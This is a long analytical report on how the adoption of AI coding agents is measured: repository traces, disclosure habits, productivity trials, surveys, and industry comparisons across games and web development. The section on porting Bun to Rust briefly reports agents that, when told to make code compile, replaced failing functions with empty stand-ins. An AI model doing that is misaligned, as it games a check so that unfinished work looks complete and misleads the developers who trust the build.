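They also read each project's ignore list, which tells the version-control software what files to leave out of the repository. If the list names an agent's settings file, someone on the project has probably used the agent, even though the file isn't in the repository.

The team sampled from a list of GitHub projects with at least ten stars, which are users' bookmarks. It removed copies of other projects, then kept projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months. These filters left 130,621 of the hundreds of millions of projects on GitHub. After some technical failures and the removal of repositories that held only personal settings, 128,018 remained. The list dates from August 2025, so it omits projects created later, and projects abandoned since then are still in the denominator.

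The published range of 22.20% to 28.66% for 21 February 2026 comes from this calculation:

| Step | Projects | Share of 128,018 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent files in the repository | 12,861 | 10.05% |
| Agent files named only in the ignore list | 2,606 | 2.04% |
| No agent files, but marked commits or pull requests | 12,951 | 10.12% |
| Low estimate | 28,418 | 22.20% |
| Assumed adopters with no visible trace | about 8,270 | 6.46% |
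| High estimate | about 36,690 | 28.66% |

The number of assumed adopters comes from comparing agent files with marked commits. Of the projects that have agent files or name them in the ignore list, 61.03% also have marked commits. If marked commits reveal the same proportion of adopters among the other projects, the 12,951 adopters found there imply a real number of about 21,220 in that group.

That assumption probably makes the high estimate too low. Someone who keeps agent files out of a project may well turn off the signatures too. Judging by their commits, projects without visible files also use agents less, so they have fewer chances to leave a trace. Robbes and colleagues expect the true figure to lie between their two estimates, but their method doesn't rule out a higher one.

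The same team repeated the analysis about six weeks later, in early April 2026, on nearly the same projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* reports that the adoption range for this older sample had risen to 26.46–32.89%. Among projects created after August 2025, it was 71.83–76.15%.

These figures count any project with an agent file, an ignore-list entry, or a single marked commit or pull request from January 2025 onwards. They can therefore include projects that tried an agent once and dropped it, just as JPMorganChase's count includes any firm that has ever paid for AI. The team's measure of intensity gives a better idea of whether projects kept using agents. Among projects with agent files and at least ten commits since adoption, 27% had no marked commits in February, and in 18% agents had helped with more than a fifth of the commits.

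### How reliable the marks are

Robbes and colleagues checked their rules for errors by drawing about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests at random and having two people review each one. After discussing their disagreements, the reviewers found no files that were clearly wrongly flagged and 15 borderline ones, such as empty files or instructions for reviewing code. They also found eight clearly wrongly flagged commits, 19 borderline ones and one wrongly flagged pull request. The researchers had already dropped some ambiguous rules, such as the one for CONVENTIONS.md, a file that can hold instructions for an agent called Aider but that many projects use for advice to human contributors.

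However, the team drew its samples for this check only from projects that had both agent files and marked commits. About two thirds of the 28,418 projects in the low estimate have just one kind of evidence. A single false match would matter most in those projects, so their error rate could be higher. Even if a tenth of them were counted by mistake, though, the low estimate would fall only from 22% to about 21%.

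A bigger problem is that a real agent file doesn't show that anyone uses the agent. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) looked at 21,078 projects with files for Claude and found commits marked as Claude's in 63.6% of them. Robbes and colleagues found a similar share, about 65%, for agent files in general, which is reassuring because the two teams used different collections of code. Where there were no marked commits, programmers may use Claude without marking its work, or may have added the file and never used Claude.

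### How the count depends on the method

Khosravani and Mockus searched a much larger collection of more than 180 million repositories from GitHub and other sites to compare how many commits each detection method would find. The most striking result was for Claude Code. In the data up to October 2025, searching for commits under Claude's own account name and email address found 28,154. Adding the commits with a Claude signature in the message raised the total to 850,157, so the account search alone had found 3.3% of them.

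They present this thirtyfold gap as a problem for most earlier studies, and describe *Agentic Much?*, by Robbes and colleagues, as one that tracks pull requests. But that study also searched for files and co-author lines, so the thirtyfold figure doesn't apply to its results.

Different search methods also miss different agents. In December 2024, GitHub Copilot had instruction files in 92,276 projects but had left marks on fewer than 0.5% of commits. Aider had only four configuration files in the entire collection, but it adds its name to the programmer's name in commits, and a search for that suffix found 25,215 commits by 355 people.

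The widest gap is between commits and pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a separate dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five agents:

| Agent | Pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Marked commits, up to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
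| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex is by far the largest agent when measured by pull requests but almost absent when measured by commits, mostly because of how people use the tools. Codex often works on a remote server and submits a pull request. When a project accepts it, many teams *squash* it, combining all its commits into one, and the agent's name is lost. Claude Code usually runs on the programmer's own machine and signs each commit there. For the months that both sources cover, a search of pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code projects that a search of commits finds. A search of commits finds only 37 of the 84,704 projects where Codex opened a pull request.

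The method also affects what agents seem to be used for. Devin is common in both sources. Among its pull requests and commits whose titles state a type of change, new features make up 45% of the pull requests but 21% of the commits, while bug fixes make up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples cover different projects, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

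These methods also make errors. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 matches by hand. Matches based on account names were correct every time, and those based on configuration files were correct 92% of the time. Matches based on message signatures were correct 75% of the time in the October data and 90.5% in the data up to April 2026. Searching for an agent's name among authors also produced false matches, because some programmers are called Claude.

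### Who discloses

Whether a commit carries an AI signature depends on the tool's default setting, the project's rules and the programmer's habits, as well as on whether anyone used AI. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examines instruction files across 22,854 active projects with at least 1,000 stars. In October 2026, 26.3% of the projects had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred.

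Some of these files include rules on whether the agent should identify itself. Among files with rules about commit messages, 7.4% forbid naming the AI and 3.5% require it. Among files with rules about pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% forbid it. A project can therefore allow agents and still have a commit history that shows no sign of them.

Most instruction files leave AI signatures on commits to the tool's default, which differs between agents. Among projects with instruction files and at least one AI signature in their latest 100 commits, Zarzycki found Claude's signature in 88%. That reflects both Claude Code's popularity and the fact that it signs commits by default unless someone turns the signature off.

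Scientific software shows how much rules and individuals matter. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 quantum computing projects with eight other scientific projects written in Python, from January to September 2026.

| | Quantum projects | Other scientific projects |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that disclose AI use, median project | 0.57% | 1.54% |
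| Pull requests that disclose AI use, median project | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Projects whose pull-request form asks about AI | 3 of 11 | 8 of 8 |

In the other scientific projects, the disclosure rate is almost three times as high for commits and more than ten times as high for pull requests. The form appears only when someone opens a pull request, so the larger gap there suggests that asking about AI accounts for a good part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, since the two groups also differ in size and in other ways. The researchers removed the form's wording before counting, so that its question about AI wouldn't be counted as a disclosure.

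In one of the eight other scientific projects, half of the commits in 2026 disclose AI use, but one maintainer made 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits. If that maintainer turned off a single setting, the project would appear to barely use AI, even though nobody's work had changed.

Quantum programmers report far more AI use than their projects disclose. In a community survey of 1,691 people that Li and colleagues analysed, 715 of the 917 who answered the question said they used AI tools for quantum tasks, which include reading research papers as well as writing code. Even if everyone who skipped the question used no AI, 42% of respondents would be users. In the median quantum project, only 0.43% of pull requests disclose AI use. The first figure counts people and the second counts pull requests, but a gap this large is hard to explain without a lot of undisclosed use.

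### Why traces give a lower bound

Nearly all the errors in a search for traces of AI lead to undercounting. Ordinary chatbots and line-completion tools leave no traces. Some agents never sign their commits, and others let the user turn the signature off. Many programmers let an agent write the code and then commit it themselves. Squashing commits removes signatures. False matches are few by comparison, although unused configuration files make the count a less reliable measure of regular use.

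Traces can miss much of the AI-written code in repositories. Daniotti's classifier estimated that AI wrote nearly 30% of US Python functions at the end of 2024. In early runs of their analysis, Robbes and colleagues found so few traces of agents in 2024 that they dropped the year. Both results can be right, because most AI code in 2024 came from tools that leave no traces.

Robbes and colleagues also found indirect evidence of agent use that leaves no mark. The median commit with no AI mark adds 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the new ones, which is closer to the 42 lines of a marked commit. They consider it implausible that people have started writing so much more, and conclude that agents wrote many of the unmarked commits. That is probably right, but people also write a lot of code from scratch when a project is new. A better comparison would be with the first months of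 projects that began before 2022, when no agents existed.

The figure for new projects could be too high. To be in the sample, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months. Agents make that much easier, so the filter probably favours projects that use them. One developer owned 110 of the new projects with traces, more than Microsoft did.

All of this evidence comes from public code. Most professional programmers work in private repositories that outsiders can't search, and AI use there could be higher or lower. Companies may pay for agents that volunteers can't afford, or forbid tools that volunteers can use. To estimate the effect on the US economy, Daniotti and colleagues had to assume that AI use was similar in public and private code.

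### A quarter of projects and nine in ten developers

The February estimate of 22% to 29% of projects does not necessarily conflict with JetBrains' finding that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in the summer of 2026, because a developer can use an agent every day without adding to the count of projects.

In a hypothetical group of 100 professional developers whose employers keep their code private, 90 use agents at work every week. Twenty of the 100 also run one public project each in their spare time, and 18 of those 20 use agents at work. Nine of the 18 also use an agent on their public project, and five of those nine leave visible traces of it. The other nine prefer to write that code by hand or have no subscription at home. An accurate survey of the 100 developers would find that 90% use agents, while an equally accurate search of the 20 public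 projects would find traces of agents in 25%.

Projects with many contributors are more likely to be counted as using AI, because a trace from one contributor is enough. In *Agentic Much?*, agent files or ignore-list entries appear in 9.7% of the projects with the fewest contributors and in 17.9% of those with 68 or more.

The difference in dates explains less of the gap. If the older projects had kept adopting agents at the pace seen between February and April, their figure would have risen by about 12 points by mid-June. More than half of the gap to 90% would still have to be explained by private code, missing marks and the difference between counting people and counting projects.

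## First-hand accounts and online communities

Commit histories can show that someone used an agent if the agent left a trace in them, but they rarely show what the programmer asked for, what went wrong, or why a colleague refused to try one. Many programmers explain these things in blog posts, forum threads and talks.

A single truthful account can also show that something is possible, but not how common it is. A thousand posts about agents writing all of someone's code could appear whether adoption is 5% or 95%, because they don't show how many programmers had a different experience and didn't post.

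### Porting Bun to Rust

Jarred Sumner's account of moving Bun from Zig to Rust is among the most detailed of its kind. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many such mistakes.

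*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude ran in parallel. One copy translated each file, two others reviewed it for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

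At first, some agents interfered with one another's unfinished changes, and others, when asked to get the code to compile, replaced the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a list. Finally, the port had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks on some platforms. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version exactly as they had checked the Zig one. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

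The work cost about $165,000 at list prices and introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. One involved a check that Zig runs in every build of a program. Rust leaves its equivalent out of release builds, so a necessary instruction inside the check was left out too.

Outsiders can check parts of this story. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had used the Rust version since June. Willison searched the program files of his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun 1.4.0, while the newest public release was 1.3.14. The version number alone isn't enough to establish that this Bun was written in Rust, but it supports the claim that Anthropic was already shipping an unreleased version.

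Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is much harder to test. Sumner also writes that the team would never have spent that year, so nobody saved three person-years. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one by one.

The conditions were also very favourable. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the public didn't yet have. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the agents could run the tests to check whether they had got it right. Most programming jobs have neither an exact specification nor tests like these. The port proves that one expert could do this in May 2026, but it isn't evidence of how other programmers work. It adds over a million to a count of lines but only one to a count of projects with AI traces.

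### Judging one's own speed

The best evidence about skilled programmers who got little from AI comes from METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict quality standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and asked them to record their screens.

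The trial covered 246 tasks and measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

These developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

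One participant, Domenic, has published an essay about the tasks behind those numbers. Domenic worked on jsdom, which reproduces most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Like Sumner, Domenic was an expert on a large and demanding project, but the tasks were separate bug fixes and features, and the participants' projects had no older version for an agent to copy. That difference may explain part of the contrast with Bun. The date explains another part, because the developers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, more than a year older than Sumner's model. The group's average also doesn't show whether AI slowed Domenic down.

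The blogger lmorchard, after a month of intensive coding with AI, objected that the trial "directly contradicts my experience". The objection may be correct, but it is weak evidence, because the trial's own participants would have written the same thing. A programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Sumner's statements about tests and costs therefore deserve more trust than the estimate of a year's work for three engineers.

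The trial is now dated. It covered 16 developers using the tools of early 2025, and fewer than half of them had used its main tool, the code editor Cursor, before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same kind of work. The gap between how fast people believed they worked and their measured times is the more durable finding, although nobody has measured it as carefully with current agents.

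### Why the second trial broke down

METR started another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It again randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI. By February 2026, METR had concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because the most enthusiastic AI users were declining to take part.

Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. This can make the measured time savings much too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no time saved.

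METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and couldn't tell how much time a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If developers drop the tasks that are most tedious by hand, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

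METR estimated an 18% speedup for returning developers, but it distrusted the estimate, which rested on only ten people. Social media posts soon announced that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not claimed this.

METR thought, based on conversations with participants, that developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had in early 2025. Surprisingly, it preferred these impressions to its own experiment, although it had earlier shown programmers' impressions to be wrong by about 40 points. But its judgement was about the direction of change, and it also had evidence from developers' behaviour. They were turning down paid work on tasks of their own choosing to avoid working without AI, and one participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.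 This reluctance could reflect comfort as well as speed.

A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two models, it can't show how much either one helps a programmer compared with working without AI.

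### Self-reported gains

With its second trial running into problems, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students (METR, 2026). The survey asked how long the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more useful the person's work had become (value).

The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value when AI speeds up unimportant work. For example, someone might spend four hours of a 40-hour week having an agent build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Together with the other 36 hours of ordinary work, the week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, which is a speed gain of 3.9 times even if nobody needed the website.

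Several details suggest that the answers tend to be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The sample is also skewed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while its staff and their contacts replied far more often. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, compared with 39% of professional developers in JetBrains' larger survey who use it at work. The survey is a useful record of what an engaged group believes about itself, but it shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about programmers in general.

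Developers' beliefs about how much AI helps them can also change abruptly. In 2025 Atlassian, which sells project management software, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, and 68% of the developers reported saving more than ten hours a week with AI. A year later the share reporting savings of ten hours or more had fallen to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

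It is unlikely that AI tools became less than half as useful while they were improving and spreading. The 2026 sample was smaller, with just over 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders, and may have contained different kinds of people. The developers' baseline may also have changed, since someone who has used agents for a year may compare this month with last month and forget what the work was like before. Developers may also have filled the hours they saved with more work. METR asked the same people about March 2025 and March 2026, and the median gain in value rose from 1.3 times to 2 times, but the earlier figure relies on their memory of a year before.

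Programming may also have sped up without the rest of the job getting faster. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss article on the same Atlassian study, reports that 87% of the practitioners agreed that AI helps them write and ship code faster, but 65% reported extra work reviewing its output. The article adds that 72% see more friction than before AI. That looks like a misreading, since InfoQ reports that 28% notice clearly less friction, and the other 72% must include people who notice no change.

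Logs from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests on new code, show a similar pattern. O'Reilly cites CircleCI's analysis of 28 million test runs, in which overall activity rose 59% while the median team's throughput on its main branch, the version that goes to users, fell 7%. A programmer on such a team could write code faster and still be wrong to conclude that the team was delivering more.

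### How a feed distorts frequency

Even if everybody judged their own work perfectly, a reader would meet their accounts in the wrong proportions. Let p be the true share of a community that uses AI, and let r be the number of posts an average user writes for every post by an average non-user. In a community of N people, users write N × p × r posts in the time that non-users write N × (1 − p), so

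users' share of posts = p·r / (p·r + 1 − p)

About 22% of professional developers have agents write more than 80% of their code. If these developers post about their tools five times as often as everyone else, they write 59% of the posts (5 × 0.22 / (5 × 0.22 + 0.78)). A reader who treats all the posts as a representative sample will conclude that most programmers work this way.

Stigma can push the result in the opposite direction. Around 36% of game workers use AI, and many of their colleagues disapprove. If users there post a fifth as often as non-users, they write 10% of the posts (0.072 / (0.072 + 0.64)). The two percentages measure different things, since the first counts only heavy use, but a reader who follows both communities could easily misjudge both.

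The share of posts that come from AI users is not enough to work out what share of people use AI. If half of the posts come from users, the true share is 17% when users post five times as often as non-users, 50% when they post equally often, and 83% when they post a fifth as often. Nobody publishes this ratio of posting rates, r, for programming forums, and it probably differs between forums.

Most sites also choose which posts to show. If heavy users post three times as often and each of their posts reaches twice as many people, then r is effectively 6 and they account for 63% of what readers see. A single project can also produce many posts. Sumner's translation guide reached Hacker News, and each comment on it added to the number of posts about agents without adding another port.

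In the JetBrains survey, 31% of developers are agentic coders, 23% are manual coders and 47% fall in a mixed group between them. Suppose agentic and manual coders post five times as often as the mixed group because they have strong views. Agentic coders would then write 49% of the posts, manual coders 36% and the mixed group 15%. The feed would look like a dispute between two camps, even though the most common way of working is a mix of both.

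### Employers, friends and events

Sampling bubbles also form offline. Employers choose which tools to buy, and applicants choose employers partly for their tools. Friends often share a job or an interest, and conferences attract people who care about their subject. This sorting works like r in the formula, except that it happens before anyone speaks.

If programmers were put into groups of ten at random, about 8% of the groups would have no heavy users of agents, and only about 1% would be mostly heavy users. People who report that everyone they know has handed their code to agents therefore probably don't know a random mix of programmers.

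Direct studies of how programmers sort themselves by AI use are hard to find, and the indirect evidence varies in quality. In the JetBrains survey, 42% of people whose main tool is OpenAI's Codex generate over 80% of their code with agents, compared with 32% for Claude Code and 28% for Cursor. The survey also found that 37% of the Codex group write nothing without AI, compared with about 20% of all developers. Someone who learns about agents in a Codex forum will therefore meet almost twice as many heavy users as the average developer would, even if heavy users post no more often than others.

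Evidence of sorting within companies is weaker. Verì found wide differences between teams at one software company, but the teams averaged only six or seven people, so chance alone could easily produce those differences. The eleventh team, where nearly everyone reported heavy use, is too large and lopsided for chance to explain, although its questionnaire had different labels.

The two mechanisms can combine. Suppose half of the people a programmer follows are heavy users, because they're colleagues from similar companies, and heavy users again post five times as often as the others. Heavy users then write 83% of what the programmer reads. Employers can raise that share further. In Atlassian's 2026 study, 60% of staff reported that their company treats AI use as a sign of productivity, which gives them a reason to talk about using AI and not to mention working by hand.

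### Why anecdotes can still be early

The argument for using first-hand accounts is that practitioners may notice a change before surveys cover it. A questionnaire covers only what its writers thought to ask months earlier, while a programmer can describe something new on the day it happens.

First-hand accounts can reveal a new way of working early but mislead readers about how common it is. One example is the claim that agents write "100% of my code", which Boris Cherny of Anthropic was already making in January 2026. JetBrains wrote the question behind its 47% average to test such claims, and the answers, collected that summer, showed that this experience was far from typical. But one developer in five was writing no code without AI, so the anecdotes had given useful notice of a large group several months before the survey.

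A feed can also show changes in adoption better than it shows levels. The odds in the feed (users' posts divided by non-users' posts) equal r times the true odds in the community, so if r stays the same, both odds change by the same factor. Suppose users' share of posts rises from 20% to 40% in six months. The odds in the feed rise from 0.25 to 0.67, so the true odds have also grown 2.7 times. With r = 5, that means users grew from 5% of the community to 12%, and with r = 1/5, from 56% to 77%.

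The weak point is the assumption that r stays the same. Existing users can post more when a striking new model comes out, and people can start mentioning tools they have used all along as a taboo fades. If users posted 2.7 times as often, the feed would show the same rise without any new users. A reader can partly guard against this by counting the people who describe starting to use a tool, with a date and a reason, since more posts from the same enthusiasts don't raise that count.

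## Games, web and systems programming compared

Many of the groups where programmers discuss AI focus on one kind of software. Web programmers build sites and the servers behind them, often in JavaScript and TypeScript. Systems programmers write operating systems, drivers (programs that let a computer control a device) and the code inside cars, routers and other machines, mostly in C, C++ and Rust. Game programmers work with artists, writers and designers, so figures for the games industry include many people who write no code.

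Web programmers appear to use AI the most. The size of their lead is hard to estimate because few published figures measure the same thing.

### Two surveys of the games industry

In the Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), 36% of respondents working in games said yes when asked, "Do you use generative AI tools as part of your job?" In a Harris Poll survey for Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, the figure was 90%.

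| | GDC | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2026 | 20 June to 9 July 2025 |
| Respondents | Over 2,300 people in the games industry | 615 adults working in game development |
| Location | 54% in the US | US, South Korea, Finland, Norway, Sweden |
| What counts | The person's own use of generative AI | "Some form of AI" in development workflows |
| Result | 36% | 90% |

The dates can't explain any of the 54-point gap. Harris finished its poll about six months before GDC published its results, and AI use was growing, so the Harris poll should have found less use than GDC's survey.

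Adjusting for job mix would probably also widen the gap between the two surveys. GDC surveyed the whole industry, including programmers (17% of respondents), designers and writers (22%), marketers and executives. Business staff use generative AI the most, at 58%, and use is just as high at publishers, service firms and marketing agencies. At game studios, whose staff most closely match Harris's respondents, the figure is only 30%, which widens the gap to 60 points. Even if everyone Harris polled had resembled GDC's business staff, job mix would account for only 22 points of the gap.

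The wording of the question matters more. Google Cloud's *90% of Games Developers Already Using AI in Workflows* (2025) counts developers who use "some form of AI", and a developer could say yes because a colleague uses a chatbot or the studio tests its levels with machine learning. GDC also asked whether anyone at the respondent's company or in their department used generative AI, and 52% said yes. Asking about workplace use instead of personal use could therefore explain about 16 points of the difference.

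The effect of the phrase "some form of AI" in games is unknown. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, counting seven kinds of AI instead of language models alone added 24 points. If the effect were the same here, GDC's 36% would rise to 76%, leaving 14 points unexplained. This is a rough guide at best, because the executives ticked items on a list.

Differences between countries are unlikely to explain much of the remaining gap. Programmers in South Korea use agents heavily, but even if every Korean respondent used AI and only 36% of the others did, Koreans would have to make up 84% of Harris's sample to produce a 90% result.

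The rest probably comes from recruitment, which may be linked to the sponsor. Google Cloud, which sells AI to game studios, released the results at a developer conference without disclosing the question wording, the recruitment method or any weighting. GDC's sample may lean the other way. More than half of its respondents had attended GDC in the past ten years, and 52% think generative AI is bad for the industry. GDC's stated margin of error of three points covers only random sampling error.

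Selection bias would have to be extreme to explain the whole 54-point gap between the Harris and GDC figures. If the true share of AI users were 69%, they would have to be four times as likely as non-users to answer Harris, and non-users four times as likely as users to answer GDC. If differences in question wording account for 40 of the 54 points, users need only be about three times as likely as non-users to answer Harris. GDC's figure is the better guide to personal use of generative AI at work, because its question is public and covers exactly that.

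Neither figure is specific to game programmers. In the GDC survey, 47% of AI users, or 17% of all respondents, use AI for help with code. Programmers also make up 17% of respondents. The people using AI for code could be almost all programmers, or they could be largely designers and solo developers who write scripts. GDC's list of tools omitted Claude Code, which several respondents wrote in. The surveys' results are closer on code alone, since 44% of Google Cloud's respondents named code generation and scripting as an area that AI speeds up.

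### What a label on Steam covers

Valve, which runs Steam, the largest store for PC games, has required developers since January 2024 to disclose AI-generated content. The disclosure appears on the game's store page, so anyone can count the games that have one, and the count doesn't depend on who answers a survey.

Ichiro Lambe of Totally Human Media found 7,818 Steam games that disclose generative AI use, about 7% of the catalogue. Tom's Hardware's *1 in 5 Steam games released in 2025 use generative AI* (2025) puts the share among that year's releases at one in five. WN Hub's *A study reveals that 7% of the entire game catalog on Steam* (2025) dates the count to 13 July, so the 2025 figure covers roughly the first half of the year.

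VGC's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* wrongly describes the nearly 8,000 games as releases from the first six months of 2025. If they were a fifth of those releases, Steam would have added about 39,000 games in half a year, but WN Hub reports that it has added a little over 20,000 since April 2024.

fragwyz (2026), in *Three years of AI on Steam*, checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. The share with a disclosure jumped from about 1% to 7% in February 2024, when the first games submitted under the new rule came out, and reached roughly a third by mid-2026. Recent monthly averages of about 530 labelled games and 1,320 others give 29%, so "a third" is slightly generous.

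The share was lower at a June 2026 event for upcoming games. TechWorld BD's *Nearly One in Five Steam Next Fest Demos* (2026) counts 1,704 labelled games among roughly 8,700. One possible reason is that developers who prepare for a showcase months before release put more work into their games than the average Steam developer, as many Steam releases are tiny.

Counting every game equally gives those tiny releases most of the weight. By fragwyz's estimate, the top 1% of games earn about 94% of the revenue, and 28% of games have no reviews. Labelled games made up between 10% and 27% of sales from late 2025 onwards, less than their share of releases. Weighting by size therefore lowers measured AI use here but raises it in the Census survey, where the largest firms use AI the most. The sales figures are rough, because fragwyz inferred them from the number of reviews.

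#### How the rules changed

Under the original rule, developers had to disclose two kinds of AI content. Valve's *Content Survey*, a page of instructions for developers, defines "pre-generated" content as anything made with the help of AI during development, and gives art, code and sound as examples. "Live-generated" content is whatever an AI system produces while the game is running, and developers who use it must also explain how they prevent illegal output.

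In January 2026 Valve rewrote the AI disclosure form that developers fill in for Steam. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* quotes the new text, which limits the pre-generated category to content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players" and describes efficiency gains from AI tools as "not the focus". PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* takes this to exclude tools that help with coding.

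| Use of AI | Original rule | Form since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A painting that players see | Disclose | Disclose |
| Code that an agent wrote before release | Disclose | No need |
| Concept art that never ships | Unclear | No need |
| A picture on the store page | Unclear | Disclose |
| Dialogue that a model writes during play | Disclose | Disclose |

Valve's instructions page still lists code, so a cautious studio might disclose it anyway. Techdirt's *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI* (2026) describes how Crystal Dynamics wrote on its Steam page that AI tools had supported early exploration and temporary content, then told reporters that people had made everything in the finished game. If so, the new form didn't require a label. Players who objected to AI swore off the game regardless, which may make other studios less willing to disclose.

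The rewritten form should have reduced the number of labels, but it also prompted developers to add missing ones to older games. Using archived copies of store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the labelled games with significant revenue got the label after release, and that these additions cluster around January 2026. Some of the growth in labelled games therefore comes from older games, and the change of rules affects any comparison between 2025 and 2026.

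Neither rule made the label a good measure of AI use in programming. In a 2024 Hacker News thread, the person who made the Steam count reported that developers mentioned "code" or "copilot" in only 24 disclosures, and in a third of those only to say that AI had written no code. By 2025 Lambe saw far more mentions, but about 60% of disclosures still concerned images. Valve's staff compare a developer's answers with the game before release, which may catch an undisclosed AI picture but can hardly reveal whether AI wrote the code.

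The label also treats different games alike. *My Summer Car*, which has sold 2.5 million copies, carries it because of some AI-generated paintings in the main house, while a studio whose agents write all its code doesn't need it if artists draw every picture by hand. The third of new games with a label therefore can't be compared with the 47% of code that agents write, or with the 36% of GDC respondents who use AI. In GDC's survey, only 19% of AI users, or 7% of all respondents, generate assets with AI. The survey also mostly reaches employees of established companies, whereas Steam's count gives a one-person project the same weight as a studio of hundreds.

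### Web programming

JetBrains' summer survey, which asked professionals how much of their code agents wrote, is the best source for comparing fields. On average, developers whose main language is JavaScript, TypeScript or Go reported that agents write 54% to 55% of their code, compared with 47% for all respondents. The average for Java and Python developers was 48% to 51%. Language is only a rough guide to field, since Go is used mostly for servers and cloud software, and many people use JavaScript for things other than websites.

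The State of Web Dev AI survey produced almost the same number. Respondents put the AI-generated share of their code at 54%, up from 28% in 2025, according to *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026). The survey's introduction, which beSpacific reprints, gives 56%.

The two surveys agree, which is surprising because two features of the web survey should have pushed its figure higher. People who care about AI were more likely to fill it in, as its organisers admit. It also asked what proportion of people's code was "AI-generated", so respondents could include suggestions they accepted while typing, which JetBrains counted separately as AI-assisted. If the web survey collected its answers a few months earlier than JetBrains, growth in AI use could have hidden both effects. The organisers may also have overestimated the selection bias.

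In the web sample, 62.9% have used Claude Code, while 39% of JetBrains' professionals use it at work. This suggests that the web sample is more engaged with AI, though part of the difference comes from the web survey counting anyone who has used the tool, not just those who use it at work.

The change between the two web surveys is better evidence than the figure for either year, because the same organisers recruited in a similar way both times. The average nearly doubled, as did the share who use AI "constantly" (from 11% to 21%). People who produce nearly all their code with AI were the second-smallest group in 2025 and are now the largest. Greif calls this "especially striking", though the largest of several groups can still be a minority. JetBrains found that agents write more than 80% of the code for only 22% of professionals.

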